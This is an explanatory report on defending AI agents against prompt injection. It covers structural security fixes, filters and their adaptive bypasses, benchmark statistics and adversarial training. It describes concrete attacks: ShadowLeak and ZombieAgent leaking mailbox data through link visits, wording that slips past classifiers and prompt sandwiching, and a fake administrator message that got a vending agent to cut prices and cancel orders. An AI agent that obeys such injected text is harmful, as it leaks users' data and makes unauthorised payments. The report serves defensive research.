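A filter that removes `<script>` tags from visitors' text misses other ways to start a script, such as an image tag that runs code if the image fails to load. Escaping replaces `<` with `&lt;`, which the browser displays as `<` instead of treating it as the start of a tag. This works in ordinary text, but if the site uses a visitor's text as a link address, an address beginning with `javascript:` can run a script without any `<`. The correct escaping depends on where in the page the text will appear.

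A developer building a page often cannot tell whether another part of the system already cleaned the text when storing it, and so may not know enough to handle it correctly (Kern, 2024, *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*). A large application can have hundreds of places where text might turn into a script, and a mistake in one of them can expose the whole application. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern, 2021) concludes from decades of experience that inspection and testing alone do not reliably remove cross-site scripting (XSS) from complex applications.

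Google moved the job of handling visitors' text safely from individual developers to shared tools and the browser. Its template system, which inserts this text into pages, automatically detects where each piece will appear, such as in a paragraph or a link, and escapes it accordingly.

Content Security Policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a site sends with a page for the browser to enforce. In the strict version that Google uses, the server attaches a fresh random code to each script it means to send, and the browser refuses to run any script without the code. A script that an attacker hid in a comment would not run, because the attacker could not have known the code in advance.

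Trusted Types covers the site's own scripts when they insert text into the page after it has loaded. Normally, a line such as `element.innerHTML = text` makes the browser treat any text as HTML. With Trusted Types switched on, the browser accepts only values produced by approved code at such points, instead of ordinary text, much as Google's database library accepts only a `TrustedSqlString`.

Google's *Secure by Design* describes how these protections overlap. To run a script in a comment, an attacker would need to find a fault in the template system and get around both CSP and a separate check on how the server builds its responses.

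According to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, Google used to find tens of XSS vulnerabilities a year in each large application such as Gmail. By 2024, the combined total for all applications built with the new tools had fallen to the low single digits a year. Some of the remaining risk came from older components that Google had exempted from the rules. *Secure by Design* gives an average of less than one XSS report a year across hundreds of applications over three years. Google Photos, whose developers used the tools from the start, has never had a reported XSS vulnerability.

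These are Google's own figures, and they count only reported flaws. But Google raised its rewards for finding flaws and added more applications over the same period, which should have produced more reports if the flaws were still there. Google used the protections together, so the figures do not show how much each one contributed.

Google's security team still has to study new attacks under the structural approach, and Google calls security an "ever-moving target". But the team can add a protection once and have it apply to every application, without waiting for thousands of developers to learn about it. Google's standard tools now turn on 21 protections by default. Eleven of these are against injection, including one against prototype pollution, in which an attacker changes the template from which a script's other objects inherit their properties.

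### Why injection flaws are still common

Injection flaws remain widespread elsewhere. MITRE, a US non-profit, catalogues software weaknesses and ranks them each year by the number and severity of the publicly recorded vulnerabilities they cause. Its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) puts XSS first and SQL injection second, with three kinds of memory error also in the top eight. The ranking is based on 39,080 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025).

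A ranking compares weaknesses with one another, so it does not show whether any of them has become rarer. The main list also shows little about which weaknesses attackers use. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* ranks the weaknesses behind 182 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. XSS is only tenth in that list, and SQL injection is not in the top ten. MITRE suggests that some flaws may rank higher in the main list because scanning tools find them easily, and that some may rank lower in the exploited list because attacks using them are hard to detect.

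The weakness attackers exploit most is operating system command injection, in which a program builds a command for the computer out of a user's text. It is the same mistake as SQL injection, and developers can usually avoid it in the same way, by passing the user's text as a separate value instead of making it part of the command. Use-after-free and writing outside the proper area of memory rank second and third. Safer designs exist for all three weaknesses.

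The most likely explanation is that much of the world's software does not use these designs. This is an inference, because MITRE's lists do not record which products had adopted them, but Google's results suggest that the designs work when an organisation applies them everywhere. Google has advantages that most organisations lack. It could afford to build the libraries, it can refuse code that bypasses them, and a small team of specialists maintains them for thousands of developers. A small company with an old website may have none of these advantages, and nothing prevents its developers from joining strings.

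Some flaws have no ready-made fix. Missing authorisation, where an application never checks whether a user is allowed to do something, rose from ninth to fourth place in MITRE's main list in 2025. A database library can keep commands and data apart in any application, but someone has to decide for each application which employees may see which salaries, just as someone has to decide which accounts an invoice assistant may pay.

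### Spam filtering

Email providers rely on detecting spam because they never found a structural fix for it. Email is useful partly because strangers can write to each other, and whether a message is unwanted depends on the recipient. A simple learning filter counts how often each word appears in messages users marked as spam and in messages they kept, then uses these counts to estimate the probability that a new message is spam. When spammers change their wording, users mark the new messages and the filter learns from them. Modern filters also use many other signals, such as the sender's past behaviour.

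Spammers still try to evade filters, but email remains usable, partly because a spammer has to reach a great many people to find a few buyers. A filter that stops most messages therefore destroys most of the profit. Bulk sending also gives email providers many copies to learn from. Filtering mistakes usually do little harm, since a user can delete an advertisement that gets through or recover a genuine message from the spam folder.

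Structural measures also help. Receiving mail servers can check whether a message came from the domain it claims, which makes some kinds of forgery harder. This check does not show whether the message is spam, because spammers can register their own domains.

Missing only one attack in a thousand would be an excellent result for a spam filter, but it is riskier when the filter protects agents that can make payments. If an attacker sends such agents 1,000 different attacks, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The agent may not obey an attack that gets through, but one successful payment may be worth more to the attacker than thousands of advertisements, and the user may not be able to get the money back. Detection suits agents best where errors do little harm and can be reversed, such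 as when sorting mail into folders.

### What made elimination possible

The classes of attack that developers nearly eliminated were ones they could block with a rule that a machine can check without judging anyone's intentions. For example, a machine can check whether a position in a list is within the list's length, or whether a piece of text came from the program's own code. Such a rule covers every input, including those no tester has tried.

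They also enforced the boundary in only a few places. Kern calls an operation "risky" if it is safe only under certain conditions. Running a database query, for example, is safe only if nobody has tampered with the query. Google's developers put each risky operation inside a small module that ensures the operation's conditions are met, whatever the rest of the program does. Specialists review these modules, and an automatic check stops anyone from using risky operations elsewhere. If every module is correct and the check has no gaps, the whole program is free of that class of flaw, even though nobody has reviewed the rest of it for such flaws. The same reasoning led Anderson to ask for a reference monitor that is small and always invoked.

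The safe method was also the default. Developers did not have to remember a rule, because code that broke it failed to compile, with an error message that could point them to the safe alternative. Those who needed an exception had to ask the specialists, which kept exceptions few and visible.

It also helped that the boundaries blocked little useful work. Visitors to a website, for instance, rarely need to write their own SQL. Protection is weaker where legitimate software has to cross the boundary. Browsers speed up web pages by writing new machine code while they run, so they cannot fully apply the rule that memory must never be both writable and executable. The problem is worse for agents, because users often want them to follow instructions they find in documents, and ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from information.

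The invoice assistant's supplier list meets these conditions because the payment tool can check every account number against it. A defence that screens incoming mail is more like a spam filter than a parameterised query.

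## Filters and patches aimed at known attacks

Screening what an agent reads depends on attacks that someone has already seen. The work runs in a cycle:

1. A researcher, a customer or a monitoring system reports an attack, such as an invoice with hidden text that tells an assistant to forward the user's mailbox.
2. The defender collects examples, often adding reworded copies and harmless messages that look similar.
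3. The defender uses them to train a classifier, add a rule to the agent's instructions or change the product.
4. The defender checks that the examples no longer work and releases the change.
5. The attacker notices that the attack has stopped working and changes the wording, the technique or the route by which it does harm. The next round begins when someone reports the new version.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case in which developers added the line "browsing: disable" to a model's instructions and attackers overrode it with "browsing: enable".

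Each round protects users from attackers who reuse old text. But the check in step 4 can mislead the defender, because it often uses the examples that shaped the change, or close copies of them. A change can therefore pass by stopping the known attack even if variants of it still work.

### Two patches to ChatGPT

In September 2025 the security firm Radware published ShadowLeak, an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that can search the web and a connected mailbox. The attacker sent the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked for a report on recent mail, the agent copied personal details from other messages, added them to a web address the attacker controlled, and opened that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer could not see it on its network. OpenAI had fixed the flaw before Radware published the attack.

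After the fix, ChatGPT could open a link only as written, without adding anything to it. In January 2026 Radware described a way around this, called ZombieAgent. The attacker supplied a ready-made list of addresses, one for each letter and digit. To leak the name "Ann", the agent opened the address for A once and the address for N twice. It altered no address, but the order of its visits spelled out the data. Radware had reported this to OpenAI in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in December. After that, ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it.

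The first patch restricted an action, so it did not depend on recognising hostile text. It failed because it covered only one way of putting data into a web request. The second patch limits which sites the attacker can make the agent visit, so it covers more ways of encoding the data, including untried ones.

### What filters look for

An **input classifier** is a model that scores how much a text resembles an attack. Developers train it on known injections and harmless messages. It scores each email or web page before the agent reads it, and the system blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained in this way, and Google's Model Armor is proprietary.

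A classifier relies on new attacks resembling old ones, which are mostly commands. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how attackers can avoid this resemblance. The attacker writes that the team's morning meeting highlighted the need to forward an earnings report to an outside address, rather than ordering the agent to forward it. One note that got past Protect AI's detector claimed that a new company policy required staff to log each calendar change by deleting a certain file. Real companies send notes like this, so lowering the detector's threshold would block legitimate mail too.

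**Spotlighting** marks untrusted text so the agent's model can tell it apart from instructions. The simplest version puts special symbols around the supplier's email and tells the model not to obey anything between them. A stronger version marks the whole text by replacing every space with an unusual character, as in "Please^pay^this^invoice". Hines and colleagues, who introduced spotlighting in 2024, reported that it cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

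Both methods assume that an attack distracts the model from the user's request. An attacker can instead present the harmful action as a step towards fulfilling that request. In one attack that beat prompt sandwiching, the attacker claimed in planted text that posting to a Slack channel required a credential check, whose first step was to invite a stranger to the workspace. Repeating the user's request doesn't help here, because the model treats the invitation as part of fulfilling it.

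A **hidden-canary detector** tests how suspect text affects a model. In DataSentinel, the operator gives a separate model the text and a dummy task of repeating a secret word and ignoring everything else. If the text takes over the model, the secret word does not appear, and the system flags the text. This works only if the attack disrupts the dummy task. He et al. give an example of an attack that avoids this by asking the model to complete its usual security routine, including any tokens, before carrying out the attacker's request.

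MELON, a detector based on a similar idea, runs the agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the user's request cannot be the reason for it, so MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. Invoice attack A would trigger the alarm because the agent would forward the mailbox both times. But an attacker who knows the design can add a sentence telling any system only summarising the text to ignore the injected instructions.

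Invoice attack B contains very little that any of these defences could detect. The classifier receives an ordinary invoice. Spotlighting marks the account number as data, but the assistant would have used it as data anyway. The invoice does not stop a model from repeating a secret word, and a model asked for a summary has no reason to make a payment.

He and colleagues argue that these filters are weak because they all check whether a text looks or behaves like an injection, when what matters is whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request. Checking the action would help against attack A but not attack B, because paying the invoice does follow from what the user asked.

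### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some target prompt injection and others target jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. All the attacks score and revise their attempts in a loop, as *AutoDojo* does. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways:

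- **Search.** A language model rewrites earlier attempts, and another grades the results from 1 to 10. The program keeps a varied set of the best and stops after 800 queries to the target.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The attacking model makes five attempts per session, and training adjusts it towards whatever scored well. It also receives the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
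- **Gradients.** The attacker uses the target model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. Nasr and colleagues found this unreliable and used it on only one defence.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

They ran the search attack on 80 cases from AgentDojo, excluding its banking suite. The table gives the results for seven defences, each used with Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Built-in attack" is a fixed text that comes with AgentDojo.

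| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed | Success of built-in attack | Success of search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. PromptGuard and spotlighting barely reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, but they stopped almost no attacks. The search was also quick. When it succeeded, the first success came after a median of 14 queries against spotlighting and 46 against PIGuard.

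The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, StruQ and Circuit Breakers train the model itself to resist attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time, but search attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case tested. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt. DataSentinel originally detected almost all injections, but an adaptive attacker could make the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

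The choice of model also mattered. The built-in attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases. Spotlighting reduced this to 47% and PIGuard to 49%, so both helped against an attacker limited to 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues expect that an attacker with more queries would overcome both defences.

At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search attacked, while the search succeeded on 69%. This partly reflects the number of people trying, since the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%. Participants did not know which defences were running, if any. MELON made their work harder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded with MELON and 11.1% without it. With some other defences the success rate was higher than with no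 defence, probably because participants differed in skill and effort, so these rates are a poor guide to how strong each defence is.

Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the search's successful attacks. These attacks used foreign languages, encoded text, fake system logs and false claims that a task was already complete, all of which were publicly known techniques. The defences failed on new versions of known techniques, so a longer list of known techniques would not have fixed them.

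The test gave the attacker an advantage, because the search received each classifier's confidence score, which a criminal attacking someone else's assistant would not see. But anyone can download PromptGuard and practise against it in private, and the human participants succeeded without such scores. A second study, by He and colleagues, found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks when it tested seven defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. The failure rate depends on the attacker and the model, but both studies found that fixed attacks made defences look safer than they were.

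Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a larger defence, because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

As in the earlier example of a filter that misses one attack in a thousand, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance for each attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for Anthropic's leading model of November 2025, from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan:

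| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because some cases are much harder to attack than others. If 63% of cases are vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success at each attempt, and the other 37% are immune, the average chance at the first attempt is 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. The attacker would have succeeded in about 34% of all cases after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, close to the measured results. Further attempts would achieve nothing because only immune cases would remain. Three measurements are too few to prove that the cases divide so neatly, and attempts that resemble one another would also slow the rise.

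Narisetty and colleagues attribute these figures to adaptive attacks on coding agents, but Anthropic's report on the model gives much lower rates for that test, at most 0.7% for one attempt and 17.5% for 200. Gray Swan's benchmark replayed attacks that had worked on several models. One version contained only indirect injections, and another added direct injections and jailbreaks. The 4.7% could come from either version.

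An average success rate can hide one situation in which the agent is easy to hijack. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a test of Claude Opus 5 in which an adaptive attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks involving control of a computer screen. With the model's reasoning switched on, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All the successes were in a single task, where about one attempt in 13 worked. If success had been equally likely in every task, the attacker should have broken into about two-thirds of them.

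Anthropic has retired the benchmark behind the 2025 figures because its models had nearly perfect scores. The replacement builds on a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). According to Gray Swan, which ran the competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The new benchmark replays 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Against Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded, as did 2.0% of attackers allowed 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. The two benchmarks contain different attacks, so the drop from 4.7% to 0.2% is not an exact measure of progress.

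*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, in November 2026. None of four adaptive attackers succeeded in more than 6.2% of 97 AgentDojo cases, even with hundreds of attempts per case. The attackers used models much weaker than the best available, so a stronger attacker might do better. But Claude Haiku 5.5 had no extra filter, so these low rates suggest that most of the recent improvement comes from changes to the models themselves.

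Filters can add to this. Anthropic runs detectors that inspect what tools return and flag anything that looks like an instruction. In a coding test of the older Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning on, the detectors cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 7.03% to 2.09%. The number of tasks broken within 200 attempts fell less sharply, from 23 to 15 out of 40. For another model, Claude Mythos 5, the number of broken tasks rose from 8 to 11 with the detectors on, though this may be chance. In these tests, the detectors lowered the success rate of attacks more reliably than they reduced the number of tasks that could be broken.

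Whether the difference matters depends on the attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the system they face, and that each failed attempt increases the risk of discovery. Someone targeting one company's assistant may therefore get only a few attempts. A criminal who sends a single message to each of many companies doesn't face that limit, and needs only one company's agent to fail.

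### What technique lists are good for

Security teams keep catalogues of attack techniques. MITRE's ATT&CK describes what intruders do at each stage of breaking into a conventional computer network, with real examples and advice on detection. ATLAS, also from MITRE, does the same for attacks on AI systems. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection has been first since the list began in 2023.

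These catalogues give people common names for attacks. If a supplier's email hijacks an assistant, the company can look up the technique, find earlier incidents and check whether its monitoring would catch a repeat. The catalogues also help people decide which reports to handle first. A hundred reports of one known technique may need only one fix, while a single report that matches no entry may need a specialist.

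The evidence for catalogues is strongest when they are used for testing. Damianakis and Psounis use one called PIATLAS, which sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the instruction. It has six classes, such as social engineering and imitation of system messages, divided into 34 techniques and 132 more specific variants. Their program, AUTOPI, uses a language model to write an attack of every variant for each test case. Against an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, it found working attacks using 31 of the 34 techniques. Three rival programs were designed only to succeed as often as possible, and the best of them found working attacks using 22. One rival succeeded in about twice as many test cases as AUTOPI, but over 99% of its successful attacks included a false claim of authority.

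A test that leaves out a technique can miss a serious weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of cases, but only 36% when the attacker had to use a technique that imitates turns of the conversation. The general attacker could in principle have used this technique too, but its search did not fully use it. Anthropic also tests against known techniques, with an attacker that combines them over 100 attempts in each browser setting.

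Cataloguing attacks can also show how little a filter has changed. Damianakis and Psounis describe a separate study, ASPIRE, which counted distinct combinations of attack method, harmful result and setting. MELON removed 18.8% of the working combinations, PIGuard 12.5% and spotlighting 7.3%. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked in at least one combination.

No catalogue is complete, and each depends on what its authors count as an attack. PIATLAS classifies ways to construct an instruction, so it does not cover invoice attack B, which contains no instruction. A team could therefore test every entry in PIATLAS without ever trying a false account number.

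### The Pyramid of Pain

In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco proposed the Pyramid of Pain to help defenders decide which signs of an attack to look for. It ranks the signs by how hard they are for an attacker to change once defenders block them. The right-hand column adds a rough equivalent for a hostile email sent to an agent.

| Sign of an attack | Difficulty of changing it | Equivalent for a hostile email |
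|---|---|---|
| Hash, a fingerprint of an exact file | Trivial | The exact text |
| Network address | Easy | The server that sent the email |
| Domain name | Simple | The sender's domain |
| Traces left on a network or computer | Annoying | A habit such as hiding text in the same invisible characters |
| Tools | Challenging | The program that writes the attacks |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Tough | Presenting the harmful action as a required step |

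Changing one character of a file gives it a new hash, so attackers can get around a hash block with almost no effort. Techniques are at the top of Bianco's pyramid because attackers have to learn new ways of working if defenders can recognise the old ones. Bianco advised defenders to look for signs near the top where possible.

The advice applies less well to prompt injection, because language models have made it easy to change techniques. AUTOPI switches technique by giving its model a different description, and each attempt takes about 0.6 seconds of GPU time. If a defender learns to recognise one technique, the attacker may therefore need only a few more attempts. Changing technique is less useful against a robust model such as Haiku 5.5, where AUTOPI found working attacks using only nine of the 34 techniques.

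Some details that look minor are harder to replace. The account number in attack B is a short, exact value, like a hash, but to replace it a thief needs another working bank account. Blocking reported accounts may therefore hinder a payment fraudster more than blocking a style of writing, which the thief can change by rewording the email. Blocking cannot stop the first use of an account, but the assistant's list of approved suppliers would stop that payment.

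## Training models to resist attacks they have not seen

Most of the recent improvement in agents' resistance to injections appears to come from changes to the models themselves, many of which developers make by training models on attacks. A model trained this way might learn a general rule, such as that it should not take orders from a supplier's email, which would also cover techniques nobody has invented yet. Or it might only learn a list of tricks to ignore. Either kind of model would do well on attacks like those in its training data, so telling them apart requires testing them on attacks of a different kind.

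### A rule taught through examples

In adversarial training, a developer collects attacks that work on a model and trains the model to withstand them. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers. To train an agent, the developer hides an injection in the material for an ordinary task and adjusts the model until it ignores the injection and still finishes the task. There are three common ways to do this:

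- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The developer records what the model does on a clean version of the task, then trains it to take the same actions when the injection is present.
- **Preference optimisation.** The developer shows the model two responses, one that serves the user and one that obeys the attacker, and trains it to prefer the first.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts the task itself and receives a reward that depends on the outcome.

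*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward U × (1 − A) for reinforcement learning. U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, A is 1 if it completes the attacker's task, and each is otherwise 0. The reward is therefore 0 both for an agent that refuses to do anything and for one that obeys the attacker.

Developers often try to teach models the instruction hierarchy, the ranking of system, developer, user and tool text described earlier, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024. It is a principle in the sense that it doesn't refer to any attack technique, but models have to learn it from examples, which may not be enough. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-20b to follow the hierarchy, yet when He and colleagues tried five kinds of fixed attack on it in AgentDojo, 47% of the attacks succeeded.

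Two earlier academic defences, StruQ and SecAlign, taught a similar separation with simpler examples. StruQ marks the boundary between instructions and data with reserved tokens and uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model to respect it. SecAlign uses preference optimisation. According to a June 2026 paper on task alignment by the same team (He and colleagues), both drew their training attacks from a fixed set of templates. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapted beat both StruQ and the successor to SecAlign almost every time. One attack that gets past this kind of training contains no command. The attacker writes in the first person, as if the model were continuing its own work, and claims to have studied a Slack channel, found that Alice is the most active member, and to be rewarding her with a link.

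Machine-written attacks can be just as narrow as templates. In the June paper, He and colleagues added attacks from a generator called RL-Hammer to the training data for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The average success rate of five attack families kept out of training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one of those families rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Most of RL-Hammer's attacks had followed the templates of two of the other families, so part of the average improvement may have come from those two.

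### Training the attacker as well

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe OpenAI's solution, which is to train an attacker and its targets together. GPT-Red is a language model that writes attacks and improves through self-play, in which two sides learn by competing. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, more than any other safety training run on record. Each round works like this:

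1. The program picks a task, such as researching a topic on the web, and one of several defending models.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could write, such as one search result, and a goal for the attacker, such as stealing private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what the defender does, and revises the attack until it is ready to submit a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider could not carry out. These earn nothing.
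5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with the task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one if it resists and completes the user's task.
7. The program updates both models, and the next round begins.

Once the defenders can resist a technique, GPT-Red stops earning rewards for it and has to find another. Early in training, it wrote crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later, it wrote passages that imitated the defender's reasoning, and the defender acted on them as if the reasoning were its own. Ye and colleagues, whose experiments on role confusion appear earlier in this report, discovered the same technique independently.

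In early runs against a single defender, the attacker, GPT-Red, often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers trained it against many defenders. Defenders with different strengths force it to look for each model's weakness. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that GPT-Red had learned to tailor them.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders over Slack and setting prices. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the agent a message that falsely identified the sender as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

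### How far GPT-5.6's resistance extends

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and held out some material for testing. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of attacks by how often they worked, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area of use and all tasks in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test set.

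In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked the model in scenarios from a public competition, which were not part of its training, and succeeded in under 4% of attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that an August update gave similar average success rates for OpenAI's tests of indirect injection: 3.77% for the Sol version of the model, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts.

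The exercise with the competition's scenarios is good evidence that the training carries over to new situations. It is weaker evidence about new techniques, because the attacker, GPT-Red, had also supplied the training attacks, and GPT-5.6 might have learned to recognise its typical attacks. The competition's human-written attacks are a more independent check, and Wallace and colleagues report that none of them worked. But in Gray Swan's benchmark, which builds on the same competition, a fifth of attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when allowed 15 attempts.

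A comparison with GPT-5.1 shows how much the choice of examples matters. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 to follow the instruction hierarchy, but without self-play. In tests of direct injection, it resisted only 5.2% of attacks that used fake reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 already had the rule it needed, since the hierarchy ranked the attacker's text below the instructions it contradicted, but it had learned to apply that rule only to some other disguises.

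Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". They hope that stronger attackers and defenders will keep improving each other. This would speed up and largely automate the cycle of attack and defence, but would not end it. OpenAI has since released a newer model, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so these figures are for the previous generation.

### More attacks, but no better defence

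In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether finding more attacks leads to a safer model. They compared RL-Hammer with PISmith, another generator that learns to write injections from a reward for each one that works. Both attacked two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 training tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and found 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and found 4,282. On Llama-3.1-8B, they found nearly the same number of attacks, 1,783 and 1,671.

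The team then trained each model on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that were not in the training data. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the markers between messages in a conversation. TAP and a genetic search revise their attempts up to about 250 times per task. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack did best. The last column is for the team's own generator, PIPETTE-Red.

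| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith found more attacks but produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings. As Zorz points out, only the first gap is large, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The others are one or two tasks out of 40. The researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the hijacking rates are higher than they would be on a typical set. The results show that nearly 3,000 extra attacks can fail to make a model safer, but they don't establish that a larger collection makes it less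 safe.

The team attributes this to the generators reusing a few techniques, which it calls strategies, such as claiming that the task is already complete. Once a generator finds a strategy that works, it can get more reward by applying it to other tasks than by looking for a new one. Both generators have features meant to keep their attacks varied, but these measure differences in text rather than strategy. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the generator met its variety target by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant words.

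Supervised fine-tuning gave lower attack success rates than reinforcement learning throughout, but with RL-Hammer's attacks, it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the Llama model completed from 40% to 15%. A model that completes so few tasks also gives an attacker fewer opportunities.

### A reward for new strategies

PIPETTE-Red tries to reward new strategies instead of new wording. To do so, it builds a dictionary of the strategies found so far:

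1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, or vector, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar vectors.
3. The program looks for 32 basic vectors that it can combine to reproduce all the descriptions, using only a few for each.
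4. A language model gives each basic vector a name and a definition, based on the descriptions closest to it.

Step 3 minimises ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁, where X contains the descriptions' vectors, D contains the 32 basic vectors, and Γ contains the amount of each basic vector used in each description. The first term penalises combinations that reproduce the descriptions' vectors poorly, the second penalises combinations that use many basic vectors, and α sets the weight of the second penalty.

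One injection in the dictionary signals that the current task is finished and then resets the agent's instructions. Another presents the attacker's goal as part of the workflow, for example as an item on a to-do list.

When the generator writes a new attack, the program finds the dictionary entries that best match it. A language model then grades how fully those entries explain the attack, giving a score E between 0 and 1. The coverage reward is S × (1 − E), where S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. The reward is close to 0 for a working attack of a familiar kind, close to 1 for a working attack that the dictionary cannot explain, and 0 for a failed attack, however original.

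The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps. It adds strategies that scored below 0.5 and keeps the old ones, so the generator gains nothing by reusing an earlier strategy.

He et al. measured each collection's coverage by how well a dictionary built from it explained the ChatInject attacks. For attacks collected on Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at a score of about 0.20, while PIPETTE-Red's reached 0.60. PISmith's dictionary stopped improving after the first two rebuilds.

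PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so the size of its collection could partly explain its advantage in the table. But PISmith's collection was almost as large and gave a much weaker defence. The team acknowledges that the generators differed in other ways, that nobody has compared the grading model's scores with human judgements, and that poor coverage may not be the only cause of the gap.

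### Teaching the agent to check its own actions

The second half of PIPETTE changes how the agent learns from these attacks. Before each tool call, the agent has to reason about whether the latest tool output contains any attempt to redirect it, and then whether each planned call serves a goal the user authorised. Tool output may supply data for that goal but cannot authorise a new one. The second check doesn't depend on the attack technique, so it is close to a security principle, although the model has to carry it out itself.

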